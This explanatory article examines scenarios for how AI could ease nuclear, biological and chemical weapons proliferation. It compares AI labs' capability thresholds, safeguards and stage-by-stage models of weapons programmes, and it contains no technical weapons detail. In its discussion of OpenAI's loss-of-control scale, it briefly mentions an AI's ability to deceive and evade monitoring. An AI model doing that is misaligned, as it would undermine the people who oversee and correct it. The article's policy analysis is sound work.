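# Scenarios for AI's effect on weapons proliferation, from limited help to automated design teams

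## What is being forecast, and why with scenarios?

Proliferation is the spread of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons to states or groups that did not have them. Governments have tried to forecast it since the early nuclear age, and artificial intelligence (AI) now gives them a new factor to consider. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain science, write engineering software and do parts of a researcher's work, all of which a weapons programme needs. Nobody knows how much more capable these systems will become, so many analysts who study their effect on proliferation use scenarios, which are coherent accounts of different possible futures. Planners can use a scenario to test a plan even if the scenario never comes true.

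The planner's problem is mostly timing. Better tools for detecting secret nuclear programmes take years to develop, and then governments have to pay for them and other governments have to allow their use. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe promising detection software that may go unused for years because of worries about sovereignty, commercial secrecy, validation rules or slow bureaucracy. Commercial competition sets the pace of AI development, and they give a very wide range of possible outcomes. At the low end, models level off at about the ability of capable graduate students, and further gains are small and expensive. At the high end, which they call a worst case, the most advanced systems may rival entire weapon design teams "within just a few years".

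They wrote that in mid-2025 without favouring either end. A government that starts a ten-year detection programme has to commit without knowing which end it is preparing for. If it plans for the plateau and gets the design team, its new instruments will arrive late. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will spend money and diplomatic effort on a threat that never comes, leaving less for ordinary inspections.

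### Relevance, uplift and tacit knowledge

The scenarios forecast the proliferation relevance of AI, meaning how much it changes who could acquire such weapons, how fast, or how secretly. These can change separately. For example, software that saves a year of calculation for a state that already has many physicists speeds up its programme but doesn't enable anyone else to acquire weapons.

Proliferation depends on intent as well as capability. In *Revolution or Evolution*, a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025) criticise writing on AI and weapons for dwelling on what people could do and neglecting what they want to do. They argue that a threat materialises only when somebody chooses to pursue it, and that capability and intent have rarely coincided. The objection is fair, but capability can affect intent. Allison and Herzog point out that a state that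 gave up on nuclear weapons because the work looked too complex may reconsider if the work gets easier.

Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with AI than without it. If a library would have helped the same person equally well, the uplift is zero, however alarming the AI's answer looks. Bajema and Zarka use the word more narrowly, for help to novices, and call it "raising the ceiling" when AI makes skilled people better. The broader definition covers both, so any claim about uplift has to specify who is being helped.

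Another barrier is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down, such as a technician's sense of what to try when a process fails for no obvious reason. Allison and Herzog think AI may erode this barrier by walking less experienced people through work that once required an expert at their side, although language models learn mainly from recorded material and so might be expected to be weakest here. The experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed doubt it. They think AI can record some expert insight and suggest fixes, but cannot supply dexterity or judgement under pressure. Bajema and Zarka qualify their own view with "currently", and expect the need for tacit knowledge to shrink if AI is combined with capable robots or if models come to match human knowledge in every field.

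### The same AI in different hands

An individual working alone gets mostly information from AI. Bajema and Zarka list equipment, hands-on skill, safety and supply as the remaining obstacles to making a weapon. Several of their interviewees observed that someone who needs AI for basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers. An organised group can divide the work and raise money, so it may get further with the same answers. But conventional weapons are far easier to get and to control, and groups that have looked into weapons of mass destruction have seldom pursued them further.

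States without nuclear weapons differ widely in expertise. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced states that know the complete nuclear fuel cycle (the industrial chain that produces and handles reactor fuel) and have not built weapons. AI is unlikely to teach such a state much that it could not already learn, but it might shorten a programme or make a secret one look less risky. A state with money but few specialists has, in principle, the most to gain from an AI that can stand in for missing experts, but it is also the least able to check whether the AI is right.

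Nine states have nuclear weapons. AI improvements to their arsenals are not proliferation, since they create no new owners, but they are relevant here because other states react to them. These nine also have what AI systems most need in this field, which is classified data and people who can judge the results. Bajema and Zarka conclude from their expert survey that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", with the largest benefits going to those who already have expertise and resources. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the core nuclear questions, most of them from the United States and allied countries. The result is informed opinion about the next five to ten years, not a measurement of actual uplift.

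### What restrains the spread of nuclear weapons

The legal basis is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and now has 191 parties. Parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, nuclear-armed parties commit to pursuing disarmament, and all parties support the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the first of these promises. States without weapons accept its safeguards at their civilian nuclear facilities. Inspectors visit, install seals and cameras, and compare operating records with the material they find. These safeguards work best at sites a state has declared. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had run an extensive secret programme that inspectors had largely missed. The IAEA's member states responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider inspection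 rights in countries that consent to it.

National intelligence services cover part of what inspectors cannot reach. A few rich states watch by satellite and intercept communications, and they often share what they learn with the IAEA. Governments also control exports of sensitive equipment, though the illicit supply network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan evaded these controls for years.

All of this centres on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Making it takes large facilities and leaves traces, while assembling a weapon afterwards is much harder to observe. Producing the material is therefore the main obstacle for a new programme and the main warning sign for others. It is also the obstacle that software affects least directly. Bajema and Zarka note that AI cannot itself produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium.

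How easily a nuclear weapons programme can be detected affects what states attempt. Allison and Herzog borrow three strategies from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A state may hedge by building up civilian nuclear skills while putting off any decision about weapons, hide a weapons programme, or sprint openly for a bomb. Strong detection makes hedging the safer course, while a state that expects to escape notice has more reason to hide.

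Detection has improved in jumps, usually after a shock. The discovery in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of Khan's network led to closer analysis of trade and shipping data. Agreement among the NPT's members is even harder to achieve. The treaty's five-yearly review conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus document for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes the conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, calling that "disastrous for this regime." The treaty's legal obligations remain in force. The next review conference meets in 2031, and the "few years" of Allison and Herzog's worst case may well have passed by then.

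In Iran, the parts of this system have failed together. IAEA inspectors have had no access to the country's key nuclear facilities since Israel and the United States attacked some of them in June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Before those strikes, the agency calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It can no longer verify where that stock is or conclude that all of Iran's declared material remains in peaceful use. In November 2026, Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal from the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). These problems can be explained without AI, and any that AI causes over the next decade will add to them.

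### Forecast, projection, scenario

People use these words loosely, which does harm in this field because readers easily mistake a worst case for a prediction. The table gives one example of each kind of statement and the probability distribution. The figures for 2036 are only illustrations. Allison and Herzog use the ten states and the 0.5% as working assumptions.

| Kind of statement | What the analyst commits to | Example |
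|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | One outcome | Ten states will have nuclear weapons in 2036. |
| Probability distribution | A probability for every outcome | In 2036 the chance of nine or fewer nuclear-armed states is 70%, of ten 20%, of eleven or more 10%. |
| Projection | What follows if certain assumptions hold | If each of ten capable states has a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme, one will start every twenty years on average. |
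| Scenario | A coherent and plausible story, with no claim that it will happen | By 2031 AI does the work of a design team, inspectors still use the tools of 2026, and a state that fears its neighbour leaves the NPT. |

Climate researchers have already defined these terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses their work. Under the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely", even if the calculation stays the same. A scenario often starts from a projection and adds what the calculation leaves out, such as how governments behave in the meantime. The IPCC also treats scenarios as sets, because the spread between them conveys the uncertainty. By this standard, Allison and Herzog's design team is one scenario in a set, and a headline announcing that AI will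 soon design bombs would be a forecast that they did not make.

### Chance, missing knowledge and deep uncertainty

Assigning probabilities is the right approach for some questions but not all, and the history of secret nuclear programmes shows both its uses and its limits.

Allison and Herzog count four clear clandestine efforts that the outside world uncovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, an average of one every eight and a half years. If such cases turn up independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one more in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−10/8.5), or about 69%. Even someone who knew the rate exactly could not say whether a case would come. Risk analysts call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty, and research cannot remove it.

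The rate itself is also uncertain. Two of the four programmes, the Iraqi and the North Korean, began before 1991. Without them the rate halves and the ten-year chance drops to about 44%. The count also leaves out any programme that nobody found. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge. Research can reduce it, for example if historians date the programmes more accurately or archives open.

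RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* calls uncertainty deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or disagree on, at least one of three things: the right model of the system, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. RAND is an American research institute that helped develop the methods for such cases.

All three apply to AI and proliferation. People disagree about the model because they disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. A far more capable AI may change little if practice matters as much as Bajema and Zarka's experts believe, but may change a great deal if it matters less. Past cases are of very little use for estimating probabilities, because no state is known to have built a bomb with the aid of a modern language model. People also differ in their values. Limits on the release of powerful AI models might slow a weapons programme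 but would also burden many harmless users, and people weigh these effects differently.

A planner who gives the plateau and the automated design team equal odds and prepares for the average would be planning for a moderately helpful AI, which neither camp expects. That plan may be too weak for one future and wasteful in the other. RAND calls the older habit of planning around a single forecast "predict-then-act" and recommends looking for policies that hold up reasonably well across many futures. Allison and Herzog similarly run their model under several assumptions about AI. The model uses some numbers from expert judgement, but they have too little confidence in those numbers to rely on one forecast.

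Bajema and Zarka preferred to focus on near-term developments rather than what they call "speculative scenario building", arguing that officials have limited money and must set priorities now. Yet they too held a workshop in which experts worked through plausible near-term scenarios, because there were too few historical cases to support anything firmer. Their worry is reasonable, since a vivid story can draw more attention than its likelihood warrants, and a set of scenarios does not by itself show how likely any of them is. Whether analysts should add estimates of likelihood is disputed.

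## What lies between limited help and an automated design team?

Allison and Herzog's range runs from AI as a capable graduate student to AI as a weapon design team. Planners also need to recognise the stages in between, because AI that can replace one scarce expert might change a small weapons programme well before any AI can replace a team. The range has three levels: an adviser, which answers questions and teaches; a specialist, which replaces one trained expert; and a design team, which does the connected work of many experts with little supervision.

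The level names are useful only if two observers would give the same system the same name, so the table defines each level by five things an observer can check.

| What to check | Adviser | Specialist | Design team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose skill it replaces | A tutor or reference book | One trained expert in one field | Experts from several fields and their manager |
| How long it works unaided | Minutes | Days or weeks | Months |
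| How reliable it is | Usually right, but the user has to catch the errors | About as few serious errors as a competent expert | Finds and corrects most of its own errors before they spread |
| Whether it integrates people's work | No, the user does this | Takes in and hands over results, within one field | Yes, and it reworks every part when one part changes |
| How much expert checking it needs | Every answer that matters | The finished result | The main decisions and the final tests |

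The time spans are rough working values. They refer to how long skilled people would need for the same work, since software often finishes sooner. A system reaches a level only when it meets every condition in that column. An AI that writes an excellent forty-page analysis is still an adviser if an expert has to redo every calculation in it.

### The same footbridge at each level

If a town wants a sixty-metre footbridge over a river, an engineering firm might assign the job to a structural engineer, a soil engineer, a flood expert, a cost estimator and a project manager.

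With an AI adviser, the firm still needs all of them. The structural engineer can ask the AI why walking crowds make some footbridges sway, or have it check a formula, and get a useful reply within a minute. The engineer still decides what to ask and notices when a reply makes no sense.

A specialist takes over one of the jobs. The project manager gives the specialist the bridge's dimensions and asks whether the deck will sway. It builds a computer model, sees that the first results are impossible, fixes the model, compares several deck weights and delivers a report that a structural engineer could approve after a normal review. Meanwhile, the soil engineer finds soft ground and moves a pillar by four metres. The sway analysis then stays out of date until the project manager notices.

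An automated design team would notice this by itself. It starts from the town's budget and a map, and asks for drilling where soil data is missing. When the pillar moves, it revises the span, the sway analysis, the cost and the building schedule together. The town gets a full set of drawings, and independent engineers check the main decisions. A construction company still has to do the drilling and pour the concrete, because none of the three levels includes physical work.

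The firm could also run five copies of a specialist, one for each job. Copying software is cheap, but somebody still has to reconcile the five reports that separate specialists produce, so the step from specialist to design team is larger than it looks. An observer can test for a design team by changing one requirement halfway through and checking whether all the parts still fit together at the end.

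### Why an exam score does not settle the level

A plateau at "graduate-student level" could mean that AI matches graduate students in exams or that it matches them in research. People often give a model this label because it did well in an exam, where each short question comes with all the necessary information and has an answer the examiner already knows. Graduate students also spend years on one research project, work out which questions to ask and recover from failed experiments. An AI that matches them in exams has shown only that it could be a good adviser, while one that matched their research would be close to a specialist.

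Even a small error rate per step can also make a long project likely to fail. Suppose a design takes 100 steps, each step depends on the one before, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing the design correctly. At 95% per step, the chance falls below 1%. If a reviewer catches and corrects nine out of ten of the 99% AI's errors, 99.9% of steps end up right and the chance of success rises to about 90%. Real errors are not this independent or this uniformly fatal, but the example shows why the level of help an AI provides depends partly on the user. The same system may do a specialist's job for a firm with good reviewers but be only a risky adviser for a group that has none.

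Tests can also understate what an AI can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, treats a single round of testing as only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools and techniques may draw out more. OpenAI also says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but passing them does not prove that a model has it. The company also considers other evidence, including trials by human experts.

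A further difficulty with nuclear weapons is that much of the relevant knowledge is secret. OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A public exam in nuclear physics therefore tests material that is already in textbooks.

### What the AI companies count as dangerous

Leading AI companies have their own scales, set out in safety policies that name the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. News reports about a model "crossing a threshold" usually refer to these. The companies wrote them to make decisions about their own products, so a planner using them to assess proliferation risk has to check which weapon and which kind of user each one covers.

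Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual Claude models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities, and a few hundred such specialists in the world. The harm it has in mind is at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

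Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier text was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. On the three-level scale, the change is more than a clarification, because an adviser can assist a team but only a specialist can replace one of its members. Anyone who reads that a model has or hasn't reached CB-2 therefore needs to know which wording applied.

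OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of biological and chemical weapons capability, High and Critical. The company's newer governance framework repeats the definitions almost word for word, as the upper two of three tiers. A model is High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it can carry a biological threat through the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. These definitions may soon change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was revising the document (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

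The definition of High doesn't specify how reliably a model must help novices. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the definition could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, which would pose very different risks.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses broader definitions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats together. A model reaches the critical level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026, Google added a lower "tracked" level for the same actors, covering attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Both levels describe the harm without specifying how the AI contributes to it, so neither fits clearly on a scale from adviser to design team.

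The closest descriptions of a design team are AI companies' thresholds for automated research. Anthropic's covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security, such as weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and better suited to current systems. A model would qualify if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if automation dramatically sped up AI progress. Google's threshold is AI that can fully automate any of its teams working on AI capabilities at roughly comparable cost. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement resembles the specialist, since it is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its Critical level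 is fully automated AI research.

These cost limits make sense for a business, but a government that cannot recruit weapon designers at any price might pay fifty times a normal salary for a substitute. This level of capability could therefore matter for proliferation before it is economical.

| Threshold | Assumed user | Closest level | Where the match fails | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
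| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Adviser | No condition on how long the AI works unaided | Not covered |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-funded team with recent PhDs | Specialist | Demands a world-leading specialist, and only for new weapons | Not covered |
| Anthropic, automated research | Anyone, including state-backed teams | Design team | Tests cover AI research only | Weapons development is an example, but without a nuclear test |
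| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Adviser | Share of novices left open | Under study, no threshold |
| OpenAI, Critical, help to an expert | An expert | None | Any of the three levels might provide the help | Under study, no threshold |
| OpenAI, Critical, full automation | Not specified | Design team | Adds physical production | Under study, no threshold |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own researchers | Specialist at High, design team at Critical | AI research only | Not covered |
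| Google, tracked and critical CBRN levels | Actors with low to medium resources | None | Defined by harm | In the category, without a threshold of its own |
| Google, automated AI research | Google's own researchers | Design team | AI research only | Not covered |

### Why the thresholds fit nuclear proliferation badly

No company has a separate, measurable threshold for nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2024 threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop such weapons. This threshold came closest to addressing proliferation, because states are the most likely to build nuclear weapons. The current policy has no equivalent, and both of its weapons thresholds name only chemical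 and biological weapons.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological threats as a research category, for capabilities that do not yet meet its conditions for close tracking. Its definition includes significantly accelerating the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected", which is very close to what inspectors worry about. One condition for tracking is that OpenAI can measure the capability. The company does not say which condition nuclear capabilities fail to meet, but its remarks about classified information suggest that difficulty measuring them is at least part of the reason. It also mentions physical barriers such as access to fissile material.

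The scales also rise from known dangers to novel ones, which suits biology better than nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Anthropic's scale similarly goes from known weapons at CB-1 to novel ones at CB-2. But a new nuclear state could change the security of a whole region with a type of weapon that other countries built decades ago. An AI that did a design team's work on an old design would therefore be highly relevant to proliferation, even though it would bring nothing new in the companies' sense.

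Even within biology, the thresholds are hard to compare because the companies measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI's High level compares a model with the tools of 2021, Anthropic's CB-2 with the best AI models of 2023, and Google's threshold with a world without generative AI. Each company also judges for itself whether its models meet its thresholds. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, and the outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

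Google expects CBRN-capable AI to give the most uplift to actors with low to medium resources, while Bajema and Zarka's experts expected people who already have expertise to benefit most. Both could be right if they measure benefit differently. A beginner may improve more relative to a low starting point but still fail to produce a weapon, while an experienced team may improve less but finish sooner. The help to experienced teams probably matters more for nuclear weapons, because someone has to run large facilities however much the AI can explain.

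### Do the levels come in order?

The three-level scale assumes that an AI able to do a design team's work can also do a specialist's work and give good advice. This is mostly true of people, because engineers learn the basics, practise in one field for years and only then run large projects. AI systems do not learn in that order, and developers can train them most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

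A structural calculation is much easier to check than advice to a foreman whose concrete is setting too fast. The right advice depends on the weather, the mix and details the foreman has not thought to mention, and the result may not show for weeks. An AI might redesign a footbridge overnight and still give that foreman bad advice. Weapons work would have the same gap between calculation and tacit knowledge, so automated calculation could arrive well before a reliable practical adviser.

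The companies have had the same problem with their own scales. In its March 2025 revision, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define tests for each safety level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It has since revised its threshold for automated AI research twice and admits that the threshold has been hard to apply, even though it can compare the AI with its own staff. It would be harder to compare an AI with a weapon design team whose work is secret.

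OpenAI rates each field separately. In September 2026 it designated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity because, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That rating is not evidence that Astra could tell a technician why a machine keeps failing. OpenAI's governance framework also has a separate scale for the risk of losing control of AI. It runs from a model that reliably completes complex tasks without approaching expert skill, through one roughly equivalent to an expert on long tasks, to one that surpasses the best experts on most complex projects. OpenAI says a model in the middle tier may have "relative strengths and weaknesses" compared with an expert. The scale resembles the progression from adviser to design team, but it also includes the ability to deceive and evade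 monitoring, which a weapons programme does not need from its AI.

A single scale of AI ability would save planners a lot of work if most abilities rise together. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed basing shared industry thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning is a large part of what a specialist does. Even a perfect measure of general ability would not show whether an AI can help a technician at a workbench.

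AI can also matter without replacing people. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that AI could greatly boost human hackers before it automates their work, and the same could happen in engineering. For example, ten experienced designers with a good AI adviser might finish in one year what used to take them three years. An observer watching only for automated teams would miss that speedup.

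Planners can handle most of this by rating four abilities separately: calculation and design, practical advice, length of unaided work, and coordination across fields. Each rating should account for errors and for how much checking the likely user can do. "Adviser", "specialist" and "design team" are then short names for AIs that are about equally advanced in all four. When an AI's abilities are uneven, which states it helps most depends on its strengths. An AI that calculates very well but gives poor practical advice is most useful to a country that already has experienced technicians, while good practical advice would do more for a country with few of them.

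Three levels on four scales give 81 combinations, too many to plan for. A scenario set can still include one or two systems with uneven abilities, such as an AI that can match a design team's calculations but gives poor practical advice.

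## How far would automated design ease the path to a weapon?

An AI that did all of a weapon design team's work would produce drawings, calculations and plans. A state would still have to produce fissile material, make the parts, assemble them and keep a large organisation working towards the same goal. Most analysts accept that AI could speed up design, but they disagree about how much of the difficulty of getting a weapon is in the design, and so about whether even the most capable AI in these scenarios would lead to many new nuclear states.

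### The case that expertise is the barrier

Allison and Herzog think AI may soon replace the skilled people a state needs to design a bomb and hide the work. They cite several earlier writers on this point, including Kaplow and Musto in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (2025).

They argue that commercial competition could produce AI that helps with weapon design, even though specialised AI tends to appear only where an industry will pay for it. Companies compete to make general models better at mathematics, programming and science because better models attract more customers. A model that improves at drug discovery also gets better at calculations that matter for weapons, without anyone intending it. The same ability could help engineers plan the plants that make fissile material, and simulation could replace some physical tests that other countries might notice.

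*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, illustrates the possible savings with an example from codebreaking. Six mathematicians earning $20,000 a month each might come up with one promising new method a year, for roughly a million dollars. An AI system could generate and test a thousand methods within minutes for a few hundred dollars. Even if each of these is much less likely to work than the mathematicians' idea, the same money would pay for far more attempts.

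This works because a computer can easily check whether a method breaks the code. Weapon design has no check that is both easy and conclusive. A nuclear test is expensive and hard to hide, and a simulation is only as reliable as its data. Generous and colleagues cite an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation. Such models learn from decades of weather records, whereas the most detailed records of nuclear tests are secret. A new nuclear state could avoid part of this problem by copying an old type of weapon, but it would then have less use for an AI that can try thousands of new ideas.

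### The case that the barrier is physical

Bajema and Zarka divide a weapons programme into five stages: research and development, acquisition of materials and equipment, production, weaponisation (turning the material into a usable weapon) and delivery. A state has to master all five, and each requires different skills. AI helps most in the first, where much of the work is digital. A design that succeeds at that stage can still fail later if it behaves differently outside the simulation or if a factory cannot make it reliably. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons programme.

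They also ask which problem a state would use AI to solve. Scientists solved many of the technical problems decades ago, so a better solution may add little. If a state's main difficulty is getting material or building a plant, a better design does not remove it.

The United States has some of the world's most experienced weapon designers, yet even modest changes to its existing warheads typically take a decade, according to Generous and colleagues. This is partly by choice, because the United States already has working weapons and can insist on very high standards. A state in a hurry would accept more risk. Still, the American experience suggests that extensive design expertise alone does not make a weapons project fast.

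In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery argues that AI, 3D printing and remote sensing, like earlier advances, do not independently help or hinder proliferation. These technologies may spread easily, because they have civilian uses and exist partly in digital form. But according to Allison and Herzog's summary of his view, states may struggle to absorb them into a nuclear programme, just as complexity, tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed the use of earlier technologies.

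Allison and Herzog reply that those earlier technologies were mostly hardware, but commercial AI is widespread, so a state will probably already have people who know how to use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of the military's drone operations.

The speed of AI adoption supports part of this reply. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, report that ChatGPT reached 50 million users in under two months, while the internet took seven years and the car 62. But they point out that ChatGPT's users already had computers and internet connections. Software spreads quickly when the equipment it needs is in place, and most states do not have the equipment for a nuclear weapons programme. The Ukrainian example has a similar limit, because drone racers had spent years practising with real drones,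 and no comparable hobby prepares people for nuclear weapons work.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Allison and Herzog accept that design may get much faster while material and physics still impose hard limits, so they cap how much technology can help in their formal model. The two sides still disagree about how much a state gains before it reaches those limits.

### What earlier evidence shows about knowledge

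The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nobody can learn to make nuclear weapons from documents alone. The American weapon designers they interviewed described a long apprenticeship and stressed judgement that computer programs could not replace.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared how long different countries took to build a bomb. Later programmes generally took longer than the wartime Manhattan Project, even though they knew a bomb was possible and some had detailed information from spies or from scientists who had worked on the American bomb. If written information were enough, the later programmes should have been quicker. Smaller budgets and shortages of material explain part of the delay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded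 that if states stopped designing weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb. Later engineers could build one again, but they would have to relearn much of the craft.

A language model that learned only from documents would lack the same knowledge. But AI can also learn by practice if it gets fast and accurate feedback. Computer programs became better at the board game Go than any human by playing against themselves, without anyone writing down a champion's intuition. AI might therefore learn a designer's judgement about calculations if the simulations are good enough. But it would have to learn a machinist's feel for a difficult material by working with the material itself, which is slow and expensive. Both are forms of "tacit knowledge", and the evidence against AI acquiring it is much stronger for the machinist's skill.

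The term "tacit knowledge" also causes confusion. Allison and Herzog support their worst case, in which AI compresses tacit knowledge, with two papers on language models. One of them, Céline Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), uses the term for something closer to a speaker's unspoken grasp of the rules of a language. A model could have that kind of knowledge and still be useless in a workshop. Bajema and Zarka add that AI may create a need for new tacit knowledge, as teams learn to work with it.

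The Nth Country Experiment is the best-known evidence on the other side. "Nth country" meant whichever country might get the bomb next. The American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the experiment from 1964 to 1967 to learn whether a few young physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience could produce a credible weapon design using only unclassified information. Three took part, though one left early, and the laboratory concluded that such a group could.

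The experiment left out almost everything except design. The physicists did not have to obtain fissile material, manufacture parts, build a weapon or hide their work. They were also well-trained scientists, so their success does not show what less qualified people could do.

This result weakens MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument as it applies to designing a weapon on paper, but not as it applies to making one. It also makes AI's contribution look smaller, because if a few new PhDs could produce a credible design sixty years ago, a lack of designers is probably not the main reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. However, a reliable weapon that fits on a missile takes more than a credible design, and AI might save much more work in developing one.

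Libya's experience shows that a design can be of little help to a state that lacks the other means to build a weapon. Libya bought equipment and weapon design documents from A. Q. Khan's network, then renounced its programme in 2003 before producing a weapon or the material for one. Libyan officials told the IAEA that they had nobody competent to evaluate the documents. An AI design team might have explained and corrected the documents, but Libya would still have needed a working enrichment plant. It gave up partly for political reasons, so nobody knows whether it would have succeeded with more time.

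### How much time would faster design save?

Two simple calculations show what depends on the size of the design barrier. All the numbers in them are invented.

Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, each stage starts when the one before it ends, and design takes two of those years. An AI that makes design ten times faster cuts those two years to about ten weeks and the whole programme to 8.2 years, a reduction of 18%. In general, if design takes a share d of the total time and becomes s times faster, the programme shortens by a fraction d × (1 − 1/s), which here is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

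The saving cannot exceed 20%, because the other eight years remain. Even a speedup of 45,000 times, like the weather model's, would save slightly less than 20%. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole system.

A real programme would probably start producing material before the design was finished. If the design takes two years, the material takes eight, and both start on the same day, the two tasks together take eight years. Using AI to speed up the design would not shorten that, because the material would still take eight years.

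Faster design would matter more if production problems kept forcing redesigns. Suppose the factory has to stop five times for redesigns that take four months each, adding 20 months to the programme. An AI that works ten times faster would cut that delay to two months. An automated design team that can revise every part when one part changes would be especially useful. A planner who counted only the original design period would miss that benefit.

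### How much would it raise the chance of success?

Many programmes never produce a weapon, so the chance of success matters as well as the time taken. Suppose a programme has to set up an organisation, design a weapon, and then produce the material and parts. The chances of success at these stages are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, each assuming that the earlier stages have succeeded. The whole programme then has a 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09, or 9%, chance of success.

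An AI that guaranteed a good design would raise the middle number to 1 and the total to 0.18. Better design could not raise the total above that, because the programme would still have to pass the other two stages. Doubling the chance of successful production from 0.2 to 0.4 would also bring the total to 0.18, and further improvements in production could raise it higher.

AI looks like a modest help when measured by time, since it saves at most 18% in these examples without redesigns, but it doubles the chance of success. Both results can hold for the same programme because the times of successive stages add up, while their chances of success multiply. Speeding up one stage can save only the time that stage took, but a stage with a 50% chance of failing halves the chance of overall success, even if it takes only a month. Design may therefore be a small part of the work and still be the point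 where a programme fails.

The table varies the starting chances to show who would gain most from a perfect AI design team.

| Invented case | Organisation | Design without AI | Material and parts | Success without AI | Success with perfect design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9% | 18% |
| State with many experts | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 17.1% | 18% |
| State with few designers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8% | 18% |
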